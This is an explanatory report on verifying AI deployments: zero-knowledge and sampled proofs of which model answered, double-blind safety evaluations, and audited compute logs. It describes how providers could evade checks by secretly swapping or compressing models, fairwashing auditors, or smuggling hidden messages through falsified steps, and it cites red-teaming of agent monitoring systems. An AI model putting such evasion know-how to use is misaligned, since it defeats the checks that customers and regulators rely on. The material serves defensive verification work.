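Developers can also clean the data before training. Diwan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models almost never memorise text that appears only once, so removing duplicates deals with the passages most at risk. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that removes personal details, and it uses a version of the model in its own work. The filter found 98 per cent of the personal details in a standard test. At that rate, it would miss 2 million in a dataset containing 100 million,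 and OpenAI warns that it is not an anonymisation tool. Cleaning therefore gives no mathematical guarantee, but it need not make the model noticeably worse. OpenAI also lets anyone use the filter commercially for free, so a rival would save little by not using it.

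## Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic commitment fixes which model an auditor tested, but it does not show that the same weights produced the answer a customer later received. The customer could check by repeating the calculation, but only if the developer handed over its secret weights. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the weights are the same without revealing them. Such proofs became much faster in 2026, but they still cost far too much to attach to every answer, so the practical question is how much a verifier can learn from checking less.

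### Reasons to doubt the name on the label

Most substitutions would save the provider money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several that a customer could not detect by reading the answer, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights at lower precision, or dropping the early part of a long conversation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds routing services that secretly use a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the output. Regulators also worry about fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model but serves customers a biased one.

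Honest mistakes can have the same effect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that host Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Some hosts matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of tool use. The paper also mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that made answers worse for weeks before anyone found it.

### How a calculation becomes a proof

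The prover first writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main tools. The prover commits to the weights and every intermediate result, then shows that these hidden numbers satisfy all the equations. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the prover shows that every value it used appears in a table fixed in advance.

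Most of a language model's arithmetic is long sums of products, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. For example, suppose the formula is *h*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four combinations of *x* and *y* give 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the prover claims a total of 11.

The prover adds up *h* over *y* only and sends the result, 7*x* + 2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for *x*, gets 2 and 9, and checks that they add up to 11. Then the verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which makes 7*x* + 2 equal 37. The prover now has to show that *h*(5, 0) + *h*(5, 1) is 37, so it sends 15*y* + 11, whose values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 4, which makes 15*y* + 11 equal 71. One direct calculation of *h*(5, 4) also gives 71, so the verifier accepts.

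A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a different line at the start, such as 8*x* + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the verifier picks *x* from two billion numbers, the false line will almost certainly give a wrong value, and the prover will then have another false claim to defend. Each round removes one variable, so 30 rounds are enough for a sum of a billion terms. In a real proof, the last value comes from the committed numbers, and the prover adds random masks so that the verifier learns nothing about the weights from the values it receives.

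The prover does most of the work, leaving little for the verifier. Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving takes so much work. First, AI chips are built for low-precision numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. Second, the proof must cover every intermediate result, and these take up far more space than the model. Third, the prover has to encode and commit to all of them. Fourth, they often don't fit in the chip's memory, so the prover must keep moving them in and out or recalculate them. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups for one 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model.

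### Measured times

The table gives published proving times. The last column divides the time by the number of tokens the proof covers.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | One processor core | 150 seconds a token | 150 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 192-core machine | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens | 2.3 |
| zkLLM | Llama-2 13B | One A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
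| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 111 tokens a second | 0.009 |

These figures are not directly comparable. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* warns that the ratio between zkPyTorch's time and Attestable's does not measure progress, because the hardware, model and conditions all differ. It adds that, as of August 2026, nobody outside Attestable could rerun the company's tests, and the company had not said which proof system it used. Solberg makes a somewhat better comparison and finds that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, though part of that difference comes from a newer chip.

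How much longer proving takes than ordinary running matters more to a developer. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a calculation that ran in 94.55 milliseconds on the same machine, about 1,600 times as long. They made proving up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its version of the model. Song puts the figure at 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

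FlashProve is the most relevant of these to a frontier developer because it hides the weights and has been run on a very large model, Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. Solberg describes two important limits: FlashProve handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only the next token after the text. An optional setting checks every token of a finished reply, but by a looser standard.

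Sable covers whole replies and texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits only open-weight models. Its proofs are also large. One for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

FlashProve's multiple is measured against reading a text in one pass, which is three to five times faster than writing it token by token. For a chat service that mostly writes, the multiple might therefore be nearer 20 than 80. Even at 20, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on serving its models would need another $200 billion a year to prove every answer. At that price, a law that bound every developer equally would not make adoption worthwhile, and the same is true of training a whole frontier model with differential privacy.

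Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a review published in September, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered no zero-knowledge proofs of this kind. The review relied on the companies' documents from May and estimated that the technology was roughly five to ten years from use. That estimate looks too long now, because FlashProve appeared less than two months after the review. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, calls FlashProve a prototype, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of it as "intermediate progress".

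### The model has to change too

A proof needs a single right answer, but ordinary AI servers can give different answers to the same prompt. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same model, with deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers.

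Sable and FlashProve avoid the problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, but this makes the model less capable. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B disagrees with the original about the next token at 13.7 per cent of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 per cent higher. The practical loss may be smaller than these figures suggest, because on two newer Qwen models the whole-number versions stayed within 1.7 points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. FlashProve's version disagrees with the original at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another.

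A developer cannot confine this loss to the answers it proves. If a verifier may ask for a proof of any answer, the developer must either serve the whole-number version to everyone or accept that some honest answers will fail verification. Song notes that these failures also depend on the model's hidden calculations, so a pattern of failures slowly reveals information the proof was meant to protect.

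### Cheaper checks and what they give up

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a few steps of the calculation instead of all of them. The provider commits to the values of all the neurons, the small units that make up the model, in a form that lets it reveal each value separately. The verifier picks a neuron in the last layer and recalculates its value from the neurons that feed it. The verifier then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check, working back to the input.

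Checking a path works better than checking scattered neurons. Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, and the path test always distinguished two models that behaved very differently. Differences between two models showed up mostly in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer usually passed even when the final answer was wrong. Tracing a path back also ties the answer to the customer's actual question.

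This reduces the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the verifier learns only that the provider did not use a substantially different model. A lightly compressed copy might pass. The guarantee also rests on experiments rather than a mathematical proof. Several natural ways of forging the intermediate values failed, but a cleverer one might succeed. The verifier also learns something about the model from every value the provider reveals, which is a drawback for developers with closed weights.

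Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, requires no changes to the provider's system. The random numbers a model uses to pick its tokens come from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the verifier share the seed, the verifier can run the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and see which token that copy would have chosen at each position. More than 98 per cent of tokens match when the provider is honest. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below the trusted copy's first choice and averages the result over many tokens.

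With 300 tokens, the method can distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the full version almost perfectly. Smaller changes are harder to detect. For example, when the provider and the verifier used different types of chip, the method had trouble detecting a slight increase in one model's randomness setting. The method needs the random seed because without it, a dishonest provider could choose among many plausible answers and attribute the choice to chance.

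The provider pays nothing extra for this, but the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights or the seed, and knows only its own part of the prompt because the provider usually adds hidden instructions. Trusted hardware removes the need to share this information and slows the model only slightly, but the customer then has to trust the chipmaker and whoever guards the data center.

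### One token in a billion

Checking a random sample also makes full zero-knowledge proofs practical, even very slow ones. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing as producing it, a provider that sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing for proofs can prove one token in a billion (0.001 ÷ 1,000,000). A service that writes a trillion tokens a day could therefore prove 1,000 of them.

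Suppose the provider secretly uses another model for 1 per cent of tokens, and every swapped token fails its check. With 1,000 tokens checked a day, the chance of going undetected for a day is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Real substitutes are harder to catch, because a cheaper model often picks the same token as the better one. If the two models agree four times out of five and the proof covers only the choice of token, only 0.2 per cent of tokens are wrong. The provider then has a 14 per cent chance of going undetected for a day, but less than a one-in-a-million chance over a week.

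Checking a sample of answers only works if the provider commits to its answers before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. The verifier also has to treat a missing proof as a failure, or the provider could blame a breakdown whenever it was asked for a proof it couldn't give.

Long conversations seem to make frequent proofs impractical, because each token depends on everything before it and a proof that starts from the beginning has to cover the whole text. With 10,000 tokens of context, each proof takes 10,000 times as much computation, and the provider can prove only one token in ten trillion. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day could prove one token every ten days.

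The proof does not have to start from the beginning of the text, because a model stores a set of numbers for each token it processes and uses them when it writes later ones. The provider can commit to these numbers as the model produces them. A proof then covers a single step and takes the committed numbers as its input. Earlier steps can be sampled and proved in the same way. This brings the rate back to about one token in a billion, though the provider has to make commitments for all its traffic. The method also helps detect a cheaper model that happens to pick the right token, because that model's stored numbers will be wrong.

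A weakness remains if the verifier worries about hidden messages rather than substitution. At this rate, a provider could falsify about a billion steps before it should expect to be caught. A token holds a few bytes, so a billion false tokens could carry a few gigabytes. The stored numbers for one token can take up about 30 kilobytes, which raises the total to tens of terabytes. This capacity hardly matters to a customer who wants the right model, but it might matter to a government looking for a secret training run.

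The million-fold overhead is also out of date for short texts. FlashProve needs about 80 times as much computing as reading the text does, so 0.1 per cent of computing would let it handle roughly one short text in 80,000. The 80-fold figure already includes the context. For the developer that spends $10 billion a year, that share of computing would cost $10 million, about a twentieth of the cost of a 2 per cent slowdown from confidential chips.

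Song extends sampling by checking random pieces of the calculation behind each answer. The checks use the model as it runs in practice and allow for rounding, so the provider doesn't need a whole-number version. If a share σ of the work is bad, *k* random samples miss it with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. If half the work is bad, 20 samples would miss it about one time in a million.

Song's default is 105 samples from each of three parts of the calculation. It needs this many because the provider derives the samples from its own commitment. This lets anyone check the proof later, but it also lets a dishonest provider keep trying new commitments until the samples miss the cheating. The design accounts for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If an outside party supplies the randomness, 51 samples from each part are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

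A provider that skipped just under half the work would still pass under the default settings. Lowering that threshold to a tenth of the work requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof 6.6 times as expensive. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The argument that this version hides everything it should is unfinished.

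### What a buyer or regulator can check affordably now

The easiest claim to check is that a hosting company is running the open-weight model it advertises. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this without the host's cooperation, by sending questions with the randomness turned off and comparing the answers with those from their own copy. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The verifier bears the cost, which is small because a few thousand tokens are usually enough.

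For a closed model, a regulator can afford to check that the audited version handles a service's ordinary traffic if the developer lets an auditor keep a copy of the weights on its premises and rerun a sample of logged conversations. The computing is cheap. Disclosure is the greater burden, because the auditor sees both the model and what customers wrote. The auditor can't run this check if the provider keeps no conversations.

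A developer that won't trust anyone with its weights could use random zero-knowledge proofs, which now require little enough computation to be practical for short texts. No company offers them, and nobody has published a test on a current frontier model with the long contexts customers use. The first developer to offer them would have to pay for the engineering and accept a slightly worse model for all its customers.

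Sampling cannot assure a customer about a particular answer. If one token in a billion is checked, a 1,000-token answer has about a one in a million chance of having any token checked. When every answer matters and must arrive immediately, only trusted hardware is fast enough. A hospital or court that can wait a minute or two could instead use a complete proof, if an open-weight model is good enough for the job. Solberg puts the cost of such a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. This is about 45 times the cost of running the model, but very little compared with the cost of a wrong diagnosis.

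## Outside testing that keeps both sides' secrets

Proof that a company serves a particular model does not show whether the model is safe. Outside testers can look into that, but they usually want to hide their test questions, and the developer wants to hide its weights and code. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, one side has always had to risk exposing its secrets, because either the developer sends out its model or the tester sends in its questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data without seeing it, has helped run pilots in which neither side had to take that risk. It tried the method with public material in 2024 and with real secrets in 2026.

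### What each side has to hide

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to pass the test without making the model safer.

When a tester uses a developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives the questions in readable form. They may later end up in training data by accident, even if the developer has promised not to keep them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of them. Private auditors also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because they can sell a good set of questions only while it stays secret.

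The developer's main secret is the weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Smaller disclosures can also matter. Some tests use the scores a model gives to every possible next token. The model calculates each list of scores from a shorter hidden list of, say, 4,096 numbers. Somebody who collects slightly more than 4,096 full lists of scores can use algebra to work out the hidden list's length, which is part of the model's design. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

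### From questions and answers to the model's internals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the lowest level, testers send questions and read the answers. They may also see the model's written reasoning and get a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds the scores for each token and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the model's internal calculations. Each higher level also comes with more information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

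Deeper access can make a test much more efficient. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only ask questions needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester with the token scores can calculate the answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for answers the tester has thought of, but further training and internal examination can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

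Outside testers also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Some testers get more access through a contract. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Deep access can also lead to published findings that are unwelcome to the developer. In October 2026,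 the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports gaps that two outside researchers found in three weeks of testing.

Developers rarely give outside testers access to model weights under contract. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside tester received a frontier model's weights in readable form so that it could keep its test questions secret. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outsiders had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

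### The rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined ran its 2024 pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure.

Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of one of its own. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and the report does not specify which version Anthropic used. The institute supplied five rows from a public collection of biology questions and answers instead of a confidential test. Each organisation put its material on its own server, together with a made-up imitation in the same format.

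A researcher used the imitations to write and try out the test program, without using the real model or questions. The researcher then submitted the program with rules about what could go in, what could come out and when it could run. Staff at both organisations read the program, and both had to approve and sign it.

The test ran in a trusted execution environment on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and one NVIDIA H100. Both sides could use attestation to check that the environment was running the software they had approved. Their servers then sent it the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The results went only to the researcher who had started the test, and the environment shut down and erased the remaining data.

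Anthropic therefore saw how the test worked but not the questions (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). The institute did not see the weights, but it could see the model's whole architecture. That was harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for a model whose architecture is secret.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people's time made up the other 96 per cent. The total excludes setting up the servers and getting permission inside each organisation. Trask and colleagues named the time spent gathering approvals as one measure of success but did not publish it.

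Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today", which goes well beyond the evidence from this pilot. The pilot used five questions and a small public model. It showed that two organisations can agree on a program and run it together, but not how to divide a large model among many protected chips or stop the timing of messages between those chips from revealing the model's design. Beers and Toner were more cautious than Harack, and thought the basic research was done but expected the largest models to need a lot more engineering. OpenMined now acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main goal, because neither side had a real secret at stake.

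### A second pilot with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced the second pilot, a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. These covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the questions or the answers, and the testers could not see the model's secret weights.

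This pilot also allowed for code that has to stay secret. In the 2024 rehearsal, each side could read the whole program before approving it, but a developer's code for running its model may be a trade secret, and so may a tester's scoring method. OpenMined's solution relies on programs being made of small public operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. A company can black out the secret parts of its code, and the software then confirms that those parts use only operations from an agreed list. Nothing on the list can send data out, so the tester knows that the hidden code cannot copy the questions, even without knowing what it does.

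The solution only partly worked. Gemini depends on Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect or restrict all of the code.

The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Confidential computing is supposed to protect a customer unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against the customer. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. The arrangement protects well against a curious employee or an accidental leak into training data, which is the likelier danger, but less well against a deliberate decision by Google. The participants wrote the published account themselves, and its first author has posts at both Google and OpenMined.

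The pilot was still small in scale. Its model fit on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires 13 H100s. Others have benchmarked eight-chip Blackwell servers in confidential mode, and these have enough memory for a model of that size, but the pilot did not use one. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of many servers as the next step. They published no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

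The method suits some secrets better than others. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends it for sensitive cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust it with state secrets. A government may therefore still prefer to run a classified weapons test in its own building.

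| | Ordinary access | Deep access under contract | Double-blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester learns | The model's answers | Answers, plus whatever the contract allows | Only the results both sides agreed to release |
| Who can see the questions | The tester and the developer | Often both | The tester |
| What protects the secrets | The developer's promise | The contract and limits on staff and accounts | Hardware and approved code |
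| Trying something new | Easy | Easy within the contract | New code needs both sides' approval |

As the table suggests, a tester does not necessarily learn more about the model from a double-blind test than from an ordinary one. In both pilots, the program questioned the model and collected its answers, as an ordinary test does. The same set-up could in principle support white-box tests. A program could examine the model's internal calculations and release only a summary, which would reveal far less than handing over the weights. But researchers who study a model's internals seldom know in advance what they will want to look at. If every new idea took another 28-minute call, 20 ideas would take everyone involved more than nine hours. For open-ended investigation, a trusted visitor with a contract is likely to be more useful.

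### Which disclosure costs remain

The technology reduces the disclosure cost that comes from leaked secrets. Testers can keep using their questions because developers don't see them, and developers don't have to rely on an outside organisation's computer security to protect their weights. Developers may also benefit because a high score is more convincing to customers when the developer could not have seen the questions and trained for them.

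Hardware that protects the weights does not reduce the harm from bad findings. If the model helps with a cyberattack, the test will still show it. Customers may leave, and a written warning from a tester could later become evidence in a lawsuit. In the two-developer model, better protection of secrets lowers the cost *c* of accepting a test, but the lost business *d* remains because customers frightened by the result can go to a rival that nobody has tested.

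Secrecy can make a bad result harder to deal with. A developer that learns only that 8 per cent of its model's answers were unsafe, and not which ones, cannot easily fix the problem or check whether the tester scored the answers fairly. The tester could reveal some examples, but would have to replace those questions.

Testing also takes staff time. The developer's engineers have to prepare the model and answer questions, its security staff have to approve the connections, and its lawyers have to agree on terms. Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, ahead of the extra computing. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each test and adopting standard procedures, so that the parties don't have to renegotiate everything each time. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this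 kind and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Participants in the first pilot asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which lets people see that a connection is secure without reading the certificates.

Outside testing also still delays release, since twenty business days is four weeks. A developer can shorten the wait by letting outsiders test while its own staff do, but the model may then change so much that the results no longer apply to the released version. Double-blind testing adds to the delay if code review starts only when the model is ready, but it need not add much if the parties use imitations to agree on the program beforehand.

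### Whether the technology helps companies avoid oversight

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use privacy and safety technologies to weaken regulation. It borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks got round copyright law. A company can use technology to avoid an existing rule, for example by arranging its data so that the rule no longer seems to apply, or to influence which rules lawmakers adopt.

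Their example of avoidance is Google's 2021 response to the draft EU AI Act. Google wanted the law to prioritize privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices without collecting their data. It argued that a company using them could not give the authorities the direct access to datasets that the draft required, because it would not have the data. The final law contains no explicit exemption for these technologies.

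Yew and Judge use evaluations as their example of industry influence. Companies describe their tests as rigorous when they present their own safety policies, but call the science of testing immature when they argue against detailed laws. Government testers can make this system seem credible without exposing its failures. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the British institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. They compare the institute's relationship with companies to the one between credit rating agencies and the banks that paid them to rate their bonds.

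Yew and Judge argue that a tool can protect privacy and also help a company avoid scrutiny. Double-blind testing could do this if a developer cited it as a reason regulators should never see the weights, training data or internal records.

Beers and Toner argue that, with this technology, companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside research. If a test can run without exposing the weights, a developer that refuses it has to give another reason. Whether the technology increases or reduces oversight depends largely on who chooses the questions and who controls the code.

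In OpenMined's early projects, the company under study could reject any research question. Beers and Toner describe one project in which outside researchers studied whether the French video site Dailymotion's recommendations favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed and approved the proposal, and the researchers found no disproportionate effect. That finding may well be true, but a company with this power can approve the studies it expects to do well in and refuse the rest. If seven of ten proposed tests would go well and the company allows only those seven, the public sees only good results.

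The 2026 pilot gave the testers more control over the questions. AVERI and Singapore's institute chose their own, which Google never saw and so could not object to. But taking part was Google's choice, and it supplied the model, a small one from the year before. A company that can choose which model outsiders test, and when, has less need to control the questions. A double-blind test also does not by itself prove that customers later receive the model that passed.

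Control of the code is harder to settle, because a developer has a good reason to inspect a tester's program. A malicious program could copy the weights into its results. Limiting the size of the results removes most of this danger, since a few percentages cannot contain hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The developer could therefore keep the right to reject code that might leak its secrets but give up the right to reject questions. An independent reviewer could settle disputes over whether the developer was objecting to a leak risk or to a question. The tester needs a similar right to inspect the developer's code and verify the attestation without relying on the developer's services. AVERI did not fully have this right.

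Few companies are likely to give up their veto voluntarily if they expect bad results. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop and point to a proposed American law for social media, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Under the act, the National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and companies would have to give approved projects the information they needed. A similar rule for AI developers would let researchers and the vetting body choose the questions, while the hardware protected the weights.

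## Checking what data centres are used for

Outside tests of a finished model don't show how much computing a company is putting into the next one. That matters if companies want to slow down together. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A company that cuts its research on trust alone falls behind if its rivals quietly continue theirs, so it needs some way to check on them.

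### What an inspector can see

An inspector in a data centre can count the racks and read the electricity meter, but cannot see what the chips are computing. The same machines can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that computing power has far more ordinary uses than the material for nuclear weapons has, so finding a lot of it is only weak evidence of what it is being used for.

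Other features of computing make an inspector's job easier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing can be measured and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. It says that verifying the amount of computing and how it is allocated is possible today or will be in the near future.

An auditor has to confirm that the computers it can see do what the company claims, and that the company has no others. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks, including plans that never mention computing. For example, to check a company's promise to use only older models for its internal research, an auditor must know what every machine in the company is running.

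Lifland also wants the checks to cover everyday experiments, not just the largest training runs. Otherwise, researchers would go on finding better methods while the largest runs waited for approval, and progress would jump once a run went ahead. Somebody might also steal the methods before they were used.

### A fortnightly account of computing

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a log of everything its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Every entry would give the type of chip, the time and the person or account behind the job. Entries for research would also include references to the code and datasets. Entries for customers' requests would record the model, the number of tokens, whether the conversation will be used for training and, unless the customer has zero data retention, the text itself.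 One hypothetical entry in the paper lists 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, with a username, a training program and a dataset.

The company then converts its chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose using AI and human reviewers. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define precisely. Its breadth makes it difficult to abuse, but under a tight cap, a safety project that also improves the product would count against the same allowance as an ordinary product experiment.

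The company publishes the share of its computing that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies these shares. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with one company's computing before and after it moves resources away from capabilities research.

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% | 1% |
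| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

When the conversations that feed into training are counted, the share of capabilities work falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in the blog version of the proposal that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress driven by AI systems rapidly improving themselves, by a year. They published in a hurry and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

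They argue that the basic audit method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep up would have strong reasons to get round it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, but nobody has run such an audit.

If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's computing, a company that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. An error of that size would matter a lot between two evenly matched firms. Such a company would still be easy to tell from one that uses 66 per cent and has not slowed down.

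Honest executives can also be wrong about their company, because staff may interpret the categories too loosely or run projects that the leadership does not know about. Dean and Larsen want companies to report through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, ideally one with the legal force of financial accounts. They expect chief executives and boards to examine their operations much more closely if a false figure could get them into trouble.

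### What rivals would learn

The published report reveals less than the log, but it would still interest competitors. It includes the shares in the table, the conversion rates between chips, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as something other than capabilities research. A project's chance of selection is proportional to the computing it uses, so the largest projects are the most likely to appear.

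A competitor could combine the shares with outside estimates of how many chips the company owns. If the company has the equivalent of a million H100s, a 64 per cent share means about 640,000 are used for capabilities research. A sudden rise in that share might reveal a large training run months before the product appears. A fall in the share serving customers could mean weak demand, or a new model that is cheaper to run. The conversion rates would show chipmakers how a major buyer ranks their products.

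Publishing later, or in broader categories, would reduce the harm from disclosure, but rivals would take longer to notice that a company had broken its commitment. Lifland considers publishing the figures useful but not essential, since an auditor could verify the shares privately. A private audit would protect more secrets, though competitors would have to trust the auditor's result.

The auditor sees much that the public does not, including code, datasets and many customers' conversations. An American company may accept a commercial auditor bound by contract, but China and the United States are each very unlikely to let a firm from the other country read their laboratories' logs.

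### Recording the traffic and rerunning a sample

Engineers are working on a method that does not rely on the company's own logs or show its secrets to the verifier. It starts at the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. A splitter, a glass component with no electronics, sends a copy of the light in each cable to a recording device. The device turns each batch of traffic into a short code called a cryptographic commitment and sends only that code to the verifier. The company stores the traffic.

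A recording device that only one side trusts might leak the company's secrets or send the verifier false codes. Cankaya and colleagues avoid having to build one that both sides trust by putting another splitter on the line to the verifier. The company then receives an exact copy of everything sent to the verifier and can recalculate the codes itself.

Later the verifier picks some codes at random. The company must supply the matching traffic to a secure facility on its premises, where computers rerun the work. If the company says that an approved model answered a customer, the same model should give the same answer to the same question. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a version in which the company and the verifier each bring their own equipment, and the machines check each other's results. Only a short, agreed statement leaves the facility. The working draft suggests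 that zero-knowledge proofs could replace the facility once they are cheap enough.

The sample can be small, as with random checks of a chatbot's answers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand. The number of checks stays the same whether the data centre produces a million records or a trillion, so this part of the cost hardly grows with the size of the site.

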